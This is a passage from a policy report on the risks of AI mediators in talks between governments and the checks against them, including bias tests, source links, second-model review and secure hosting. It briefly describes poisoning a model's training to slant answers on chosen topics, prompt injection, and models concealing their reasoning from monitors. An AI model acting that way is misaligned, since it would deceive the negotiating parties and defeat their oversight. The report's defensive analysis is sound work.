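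The operator of an AI mediator can similarly influence the outcome. Asking participants "Should the crossing reopen?" leads to a different discussion from asking "What should happen before the crossing reopens?" On a bridging platform, the operator can give a small community something close to a veto by treating it as a separate group, or remove that power by merging it with a larger one. An operator who sees the ratings before choosing the counting rule can pick the rule that makes their preferred option win.

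Because a language model's drafts vary between runs, an operator can run it repeatedly on the same opinions and show participants only the draft the operator likes. If one run in ten produces a favourable draft, twenty runs give an 88% chance of getting at least one. This would be hard to detect, because the model would have written every word and a log of the final run would look normal.

#### Old tricks of chairs and drafters

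Committee chairs have long had a comparable power when they set the order of votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the underlying problem to the French thinker Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that majority preferences can be circular. The nine people in the earlier example have such preferences: X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. If a chair holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the result depends on which pair goes first. Z wins if the first vote is X against Y, X wins if it is Y against Z, and Y wins if it is X against Z. The chair can therefore get any of the three results even if everyone votes honestly.

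The Schulze method prevents this trick because it compares all the pairs at once. In that respect, an AI mediator with a fixed rule is safer than a committee with a manipulative chair. But the operator still decides which drafts are compared.

People who summarise messages have even more scope to manipulate them. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck edited a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador, mostly by cutting words, so that it sounded like an exchange of insults. He released it to the press, and France declared war within a week. An operator could produce the same kind of summary by telling a model to be brief and leave out courtesies.

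There is evidence that an operator's instructions can change a model's political output. In the audit of Grok, one general guideline biased its comments on posts about abortion, perhaps unintentionally. In May 2025, Grok's developer, xAI, said that an unauthorised change to its instructions had caused it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed quickly because the remarks were out of place. A change that made the model only slightly more sympathetic to one side's security concerns would be much harder to spot.

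### Suppliers and governments

If the company that supplies the model manipulates the process, the operator may be as unaware of it as the participants. Tessler and colleagues, who work for such a company, leave open who should train and run an AI mediator and how to keep it secure. A government could use a supplier to read the parties' confidential messages, change the model or cut off access to it.

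Secretly reading the parties' messages is the best-documented danger, and it long predates language models. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world, and rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages. According to a 2020 investigation by The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, American intelligence monitored Anwar Sadat's communications with Cairo during the Camp David talks, which the United States was mediating.

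An AI mediator would be an even more attractive target. Encrypted telegrams contain what a delegation chooses to report, whereas a caucus system collects each side's priorities and limits directly and stores them in one place. Governments can also get data legally. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, US authorities can order American companies to hand over data that they store abroad. There seems to be no public evidence that any government has obtained a negotiating position from an AI company, but a victim might never find out.

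Changing the model is a more speculative threat. Somebody with access to its training could give it a slight preference for one country's wording, or plant texts in the training data that affect its answers only on certain subjects. Gudiño and colleagues suggest that security procedures can in principle prevent attacks that need this much access. These procedures help against intruders, but they don't stop a company from altering its own model or a government from compelling it to. Even a small slant could matter if it grew with repeated use, as in the calculations by Tsirtsis and colleagues. Delegates could test the model before the talks, but whoever hosts it can change it afterwards without any visible sign.

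A state can cut off access to a mediation system without any technical skill by putting pressure on the company that provides it. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had never stopped providing services to the court. Whatever happened in that case, a mediator whose system depends on one foreign company has to consider what a government could do if the talks went against it. The parties might have put months of drafts and private comments into the system before losing access.

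Most of these threats are new versions of old ones, since states have always pressured, bugged and bribed human envoys. But unlike a compromised envoy, who affects one negotiation, a compromised model could be drafting the text in several at once while also advising the delegations that have to decide whether to accept it.

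## Tests and rules that could check these risks

A delegation can test how an AI mediator behaves, ask where each clause of a draft came from, and refuse to sign, even though it cannot inspect the underlying language model for tampering or bias from its training. Researchers have tried some of these checks on summaries and legal analysis, but hardly any on an AI mediator in real talks.

### Before talks

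#### Choosing the model and its instructions together

Two governments could choose an AI mediator together, as companies in a dispute often choose an arbitrator. Each would read the mediator's full instructions and object to any phrase it distrusted, including general guidelines like the one that tilted Grok. They would also agree in advance on the counting rule and the number of drafts per round, and log every run, so that an operator could not keep rerunning the system until it produced a convenient draft. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a signed "deliberation constitution" that limits how far anyone may later adjust the system's priorities, such as the weight it gives to endorsement or to minority views.

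The choice of supplier matters too. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The models read short scenarios, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven showed little national preference before this training. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China by average odds of about 18 to 1.

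Chatbot training moved answers against China in the three Western models and towards it in three of the four Chinese ones, so six of the seven families moved in the direction one might guess from the developer's home country. A pattern at least this lopsided has a 12.5% chance of arising by luck, and Qwen was the only Chinese model that clearly favoured China after the training. Still, a government has good reason to distrust a model from its opponent's country. It should also test the finished chatbot, because a test of the earlier version of Qwen would have found almost no bias.

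Having the parties choose the AI mediator jointly costs little money, but it gives them one more thing to negotiate. It does not catch a bias that neither side knows about, and it favours the delegation with better engineers. No two governments appear to have tried it.

#### Swapping the parties' names

In a mirrored test, the tester gives the mediator the same dispute twice, with the parties' names swapped the second time. In the dispute over the dam, country P would be upstream of country Q in the first version and downstream in the second. Reviewers then mark which country each draft favours, if either.

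If both drafts favour the upstream country, the names made no difference, but if both favour P, they probably did. Suppose a tester runs 200 mirrored pairs and finds 40 in which both drafts favour the same country, with 28 favouring P and 12 favouring Q. An unbiased mediator might also produce some pairs like these, because its drafts vary from run to run, but each would be as likely to favour Q as P. It would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 2% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence of a bias towards P. A split of 24 to 16 would be much weaker evidence, since chance alone produces one at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

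A pass is less informative than a failure. If 60% of a mediator's one-sided pairs favoured P, a test with 40 of them would detect the bias only about one time in five at the usual 5% threshold. Raising that to four times in five would take about 200 one-sided pairs. If one-sided pairs turned up at the same rate, the tester would need 1,000 mirrored pairs, or 2,000 drafts. A model could write them quickly, but reviewers who spent five minutes on each would need nearly 170 hours.

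The pairs should also come from many different disputes, because pairs built from one story tend to go wrong together. In the closest test so far, Abboud and colleagues used 61 scenario templates and allowed for this in their calculations. To check the scoring model for bias, they also hid the countries' names from it, and its scores hardly changed. But their test was in English and covered legal analysis, so it is weak evidence of how a model would reconcile two governments' papers. Nobody appears to have published a mirrored test of an AI mediator's drafts.

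Test questions need careful wording. Bladon and Bent asked about each scenario twice, once about which country had acted more justifiably and once about which had acted less justifiably. If a model really prefers one country, its answer should reverse when the question does. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios produced this reversal in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language, so they based their main results on those 31 scenarios. A tester who asked just one question could mistake a habit of choosing the first answer for national bias.

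Mirrored tests have two larger gaps. Real countries are not interchangeable, so a model may reject a swapped scenario as implausible. In 22% of the pairs of rival countries used by Abboud and colleagues, Qwen3.5 122B dismissed the story for only one of the two countries. Mirrored tests also miss bias towards a role. A mediator that always favoured upstream states would pass, but if P really is upstream, Q would lose every time. Only people who know about rivers and water law are likely to notice this bias.

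#### Changing the order and the language

Testers can also keep the names fixed and change the order of the papers given to the model. The evidence on how much order matters is mixed. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise European Parliament debates and found that the models systematically left out speeches from the middle. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of order in long lists of public comments.

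*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that the order of articles had only minimal effects on summaries of political news. Putting the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first typically changed a summary's score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, that score counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a summary can score well on such measures even if it turns a speaker's opposition into support. A mediator doesn't need to settle whether order matters in general, because running the same two papers through the system in both orders takes very little effort.

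Testing a model in different languages is more expensive. Bladon and Bent found that the French model Mistral disfavoured France by about 4 to 1 when they asked in English and favoured it by about 1.6 to 1 when they asked in French. The English figure is unreliable because the model seldom gave a usable answer. They also used a language model to translate the scenarios. Before real talks, professional translators would have to check every version, because a mistranslation can skew the answers in a way that looks like bias in the model.

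### During talks

#### Linking each clause to its source

As the system drafts a text, it can link each clause to the submissions behind it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes how software could split the draft into short clauses and score how closely each one matches each submission. Since similar wording does not prove influence, the system then removes a submission and has the model write the clause again. If the clause changes a lot, the submission probably influenced it. A reader would see a note that the clause probably came from, say, submissions 47 and 92, with a confidence score.

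A model's drafts vary even when its input stays the same, so the removal test needs repeating. Suppose that, in the consultation about the border crossing, a promise to search for the missing appears in nine of ten drafts when the model has the families' letters and in two of ten when it does not. That would be good evidence that the letters led the model to include the promise. If 30 families wrote much the same letter, removing one would change nothing, so the tester would have to remove all 30. Testing a thousand submissions separately, ten times each, would take 10,000 drafts, so an operator would probably test only those that closely match a disputed clause.

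The links expose claims that nobody made. They also help participants find omissions if participants can search from their own letter to the clauses it influenced. A family that found no clause could then challenge the draft. The proposal gives each participant three such challenges per round, and up to five for people from groups that the draft represents poorly.

To catch reversed positions, someone who has not seen the submissions could read the draft and write down what each party seems to want. Each party could then correct the description. Cunningham and colleagues automated a version of this for the parliamentary debates. Their software reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary and compared it with the original speech.

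In caucus mediation, source links could reveal confidential information. If P saw that a clause came from Q's private paper, P would learn what Q was willing to offer. Each delegation should therefore see only the links to its own papers, and the mediator would have to check the rest. CMI's Yemen consultation used software that links claims to quotations, but nobody seems to have tried the removal test in a mediation.

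#### Letting parties correct predictions

A system like the Habermas Machine discards most drafts based on predicted rankings. Letting people correct the predictions, as Tessler and colleagues suggest, could save a good draft that the system would otherwise discard before anyone read it.

Most people would not check every prediction, so the software could ask each member only about the ones that decide the result. To find these, it would reverse each close preference in turn, rerun the count and see whether the winner changes. Some people would still not answer, much as most Habermolt users did not correct their agents.

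A delegation that can correct the mediator's prediction of what its government will accept also has another chance to misstate its preferences. An accurate prediction is valuable intelligence, so only that delegation and the mediator should see it.

The operator can also use participants' real rankings to check whether the model predicts everyone's preferences equally well, which Tessler and colleagues argue fairness requires. If it got 85% of one side's choices right and 65% of the other's, the second side's votes would in effect be miscounted more often, and an overall accuracy of 75% would hide this. The check takes little extra work because the system already collects the rankings, but it needs more of them than a few small meetings would supply. Tessler and colleagues have not reported a trial of live correction.

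#### Asking a second model

A model from another supplier can check the first model's draft for loaded words, unequal obligations or missing points. It is more likely than the first model to detect that model's quirks. But it will miss any bias the two share, and they may share some because many models are trained on much the same text.

Abboud and colleagues' results suggest that a second model is more reliable about averages than about single documents. They scored all their answers with Claude Opus 4.5 and again with GLM-4.7, from a different supplier. GLM saw more bias, by 1.5 to 2.2 points on a 15-point scale, but the two ranked the tested models almost identically and reached the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. On 50 individual pairs of answers, two human reviewers agreed with each other much better than either model agreed with them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect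 agreement, the humans scored 0.75, Claude 0.50 and GLM 0.33. (Half of those pairs were deliberately difficult. On the other half, the models did nearly as well as the humans.)

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries, then swapped the order and had them choose again. The swap reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent. Choosing by coin toss would reverse it in 50%. Some reversals may come from pairs of nearly equal quality, because the models had to pick a winner. The tests also compared two summaries, whereas a mediator usually needs a verdict on one draft.

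An operator should therefore ask for each comparison in both orders and ignore verdicts that change with the order. Asking a specific question, such as "which duties fall on only one side?", is probably safer than asking which draft is fairer, because a person can check the answer against the text. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which AI-written criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries. The second check costs little to run, but running it means sharing the parties' draft with another company unless the mediator hosts both models.

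The first model's written reasoning is not a sufficient check. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what that reasoning shows.

#### Drafting in small groups and merging the results

Tessler and colleagues' plan for 100 tables of ten is an example of hierarchical aggregation, in which small parts are summarised first and the summaries are then combined. Cunningham and colleagues tested the idea on parliamentary debates. A model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then merged these summaries. This significantly reduced the bias against speeches in the middle of a debate for all five models, whereas telling a model to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not. But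 merging in steps did not remove the advantage of left-of-centre parties over others, or of English speakers over speakers of other languages.

The fixed headings may matter, because Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which merging in steps improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but worsened summaries of other texts. In talks between governments, a mediator could summarise each delegation's paper separately under the same headings before comparing them. Each delegation could then approve its own summary before the model drafts anything.

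The method takes more computing and more of the participants' time. It can also drop a view spread thinly across many tables. To limit this, each table could send forward a list of the points it left out, and the organisers could count how often each point recurs. The evidence so far comes from summaries, and no one has tested a compromise that a thousand people built this way.

### After drafting

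#### A vote counted by side

In a ratification vote, the participants accept or reject the finished text. The organisers count each side separately so that a large side cannot outvote a small one, as happened in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue. The approval rate should be calculated from everyone who started, including people who left early. If eight of a side's 20 members walk out and 11 of the remaining 12 vote yes, approval is 92% of those present but only 55% of those who started. The ballot also needs an option to reject every draft, or people may endorse the less bad of two texts when they would have signed neither. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes making human ratification compulsory and giving participants a veto.

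Such a vote shows when one side will not accept a text. Citizens can vote quickly, but governments may need weeks to consult their capitals. The vote cannot show whether the system steered people beforehand, and approval may be easy to obtain. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people negotiated a sale, and a language model then confidentially proposed a revised deal. Both people accepted the revision in 86.7% of pairs. The revisions may have merited this approval, but the researchers also think that people treated the model as a neutral intermediary, and a vote cannot distinguish between these explanations.

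#### A minority report

Dissenters can attach a minority report, a short statement of what they reject and why. They should write it themselves, because a model that blurred their view in the main text could blur it again. A slate of statements can help the organisers find dissenting groups, but a minority report also protects people whose group is too small to be represented on the slate.

A dissenting report keeps an objection on record for the officials who have to carry out the agreement. It doesn't help people who never joined the consultation or who had already given up their objection. In a war, it could also identify dissenters to people who might harm them, so some dissenters would need to submit their objections anonymously. Courts and parliamentary committees have long published dissenting opinions, but no trial of an AI mediator seems to have included a dissenting report.

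Governments have a rough equivalent in treaty reservations. A state that joins a treaty with many members can often add a reservation that excludes or changes a particular obligation. This does not work for a treaty between two states, because a reservation would in effect be a new offer.

#### Measuring results, participation and satisfaction separately

The negotiation experiment also shows why organisers should not rely on one measure of success. The model's proposals raised satisfaction with the final agreement by 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but left the price unchanged in 73 of 75 pairs. Instead, they added terms such as payment dates, transfer arrangements and documents. Every proposal contained such terms, compared with 16% of the agreements that those pairs had first reached on their own. Organisers who looked only at the price would conclude that the model had done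 nothing, and they might think it had found a fairer price if they looked only at satisfaction.

The opposite can happen too. In the charity study, participants felt heard while the facilitator shifted money away from one cause. Organisers should therefore report what each side gained and gave up, how much its members took part, and how satisfied they were.

The first risk is the hardest to measure in real talks, because nobody knows what the parties would have agreed to without the system. An operator could estimate it roughly beforehand by having former diplomats role-play the dispute several times with the AI mediator and several times without it. This would be expensive, and the role-players would have nothing at stake, but it might show that one side regularly does worse when the AI drafts the text.

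### Who runs the system and who answers for it

#### Ownership and hosting

The mediator can stop a host from changing the model after the tests by choosing an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and running a fixed copy on its own computers. Each party can keep a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Abboud and colleagues used such fingerprints to protect their record of answers and scores. With a commercial model that runs on the supplier's computers, the parties have to trust the supplier's word that the model hasn't changed.

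A neutral state or an international organisation could host the system, or each party could run an identical copy and compare the results. Each option has drawbacks. A local copy needs secure machines and skilled staff, and an open model may be less capable than the best commercial one. Local hosting also would not remove any bias already in the system's files.

#### Secrecy and audit

An auditor needs records of what the system did, but the parties want as few people as possible to see them. CMI advises organisers of digital consultations never to store non-essential data about participants. This protects them but can make later investigation harder.

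A workable compromise would be to keep the instructions, the model version, all drafts and the final votes, and to delete names and voice recordings once people have checked the transcripts. For talks between governments, the parties could seal the full log and let a jointly appointed auditor open it only after a formal complaint. They would have to agree in advance on who can complain and when to destroy the log, because a side that dislikes the result may want to publish whatever embarrasses its opponent.

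#### The right to leave

A party that loses confidence in the software should be able to reject it without ending the mediation. The human mediator therefore needs enough staff to read and draft without it. That party should also be able to have its private submissions deleted, and the contract should forbid the supplier from training models on them. Deletion has limits, since the other side may already have read a draft that drew on those submissions.

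#### The text's legal standing

A draft from an AI mediator does not bind a state until the state agrees to be bound, but it could still matter in a later dispute. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, judges may look at a treaty's preparatory work when the treaty's wording is unclear, and a lawyer could argue that the AI's earlier drafts count as preparatory work. If the parties left a phrase ambiguous on purpose, a log of the model's explanation of that phrase could undo the compromise years later. The parties should agree at the start whether anyone may cite the drafts and logs.

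The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) held a colloquium on AI in dispute resolution in February 2026. One topic was whether an arbitrator's use of AI affects the enforcement of a decision. UNCITRAL's work concerns commercial disputes, so it would not settle the status of a ceasefire text.

#### Responsibility for errors

Someone must be accountable for a wrong translation or a leaked concession. At a 2026 panel on AI and diplomacy, Charlie Posniak of Harvard's Belfer Center argued that language models are too opaque to provide that accountability by themselves, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models entirely separate from formal democratic decisions.

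Human oversight, the usual safeguard, adds little protection if the reviewer approves every draft without reading it closely. Robyn Scott, who runs a training company for public servants, told the same panel that people "sleep at the wheel" once a system is usually right. A stricter rule would require a named mediator to sign each draft and record what they checked. The supplier would answer for security failures, and each government would remain responsible for checking the final text in its own language.

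### Current guidance for mediators

CMI launched ten *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* in March 2026 and applies them to its own work. Under the principles, AI may support decisions but not make them, and responsibility always stays with people. Participants should understand how a tool works and be able to choose whether and how a process uses it. CMI also commits to stop using AI when it no longer serves peace.

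In April 2026 CMI published more practical advice on digital inclusion, produced in partnership with UN DPPA, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, and the governments of Finland and Norway. It matches risks to remedies. Against surveillance, for example, it recommends encryption and platforms that do not record internet addresses. To avoid raising false hopes, it recommends that organisers show how people's contributions influenced the outcome. It also advises organisers to return to traditional methods if a digital tool increases the danger to participants.

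The United Nations has had general principles for its agencies' use of AI since 2022. They require human oversight, data protection and audit mechanisms, but they cover everything from payroll to aid and are not specific to mediation. UN DPPA trains its political officers to use language models for conflict analysis and briefings in line with UN guidance on ethical AI. At a training session in May 2026, UNRCCA, the UN's preventive diplomacy centre for Central Asia, stressed human oversight as a way to protect political neutrality.

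The CMI and UN principles largely agree on values. CMI's are clearer about consent and about when to stop, while the UN's go further on audit. But neither set specifies how many mirrored tests a system must pass, who would run them, or what happens if it fails, so a mediator could follow every principle in good faith and still use a biased model.

Guidance for mediators in private disputes deals more with everyday practice. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) list possible uses for mediators, parties and institutions, all subject to safeguards. Singapore Mediation Centre's *SMC Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) offers wording for telling the parties that the mediator assesses AI output independently, and that they can raise concerns or ask which tools the mediator uses. UMass Amherst (2026) announced guidance in April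 for mediators, judges and arbitrators. Two bodies produced it, and the International Organization for Standardization had already adopted their earlier standards for online dispute resolution. A peace envoy could use the Singapore wording almost unchanged, though disclosure alone does not reveal a bias that the mediator has failed to notice.

People also need to know the rules they are meant to follow. Scott reported a survey of 5,000 public servants in which more than 90% saw great potential for AI in government, but only 26% said they understood their own country's ethical framework for it.

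### Which check fits which risk

| Risk | Most useful checks | What they can miss | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias towards a country | Mirrored tests with swapped names | Bias towards a role, such as the upstream state | On legal analysis and simple judgements |
| Bias from order or language | Reruns in other orders and languages; separate summaries merged later | Gaps between parties or languages that merging does not close | On summaries and simple judgements |
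| Steering by a facilitator | Results, participation and satisfaction measured separately; role-plays with and without the system | Small shifts, and what would have happened in the real talks | In experiments, not in official talks |
| Wrongly predicted preferences | Correction by the party concerned; accuracy compared by side | Deliberate misstatements | Live correction only proposed |
| Invented or reversed claims | Source links; each party checks how the draft describes it | Influence that leaves no similar wording | Links to quotations in Yemen; removal tests only proposed |
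| Lost dissent | Searches from submission to draft; minority report | People who stayed away or gave up | Minority reports not yet tried with AI mediators |
| One side outvoted | Ratification vote counted by side | Steering before the vote | With Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders |
| False positions and fake participants | Identity checks; a final choice between two texts | Bluffing about what a party can accept | Identity checks widely, but they can endanger people in a war |
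| Prompt injection | Injection filters; small groups; a second model | New kinds of attack | Filters in laboratory tests |
| Operator selects a favourable draft | Jointly agreed instructions; a log of every run | Bias in the choice of question | Not between governments |
| Supplier or state reads or alters the system | Local hosting; fingerprints of the model files | Tampering before the parties received the files | Fingerprints in research; no known use in peace talks |
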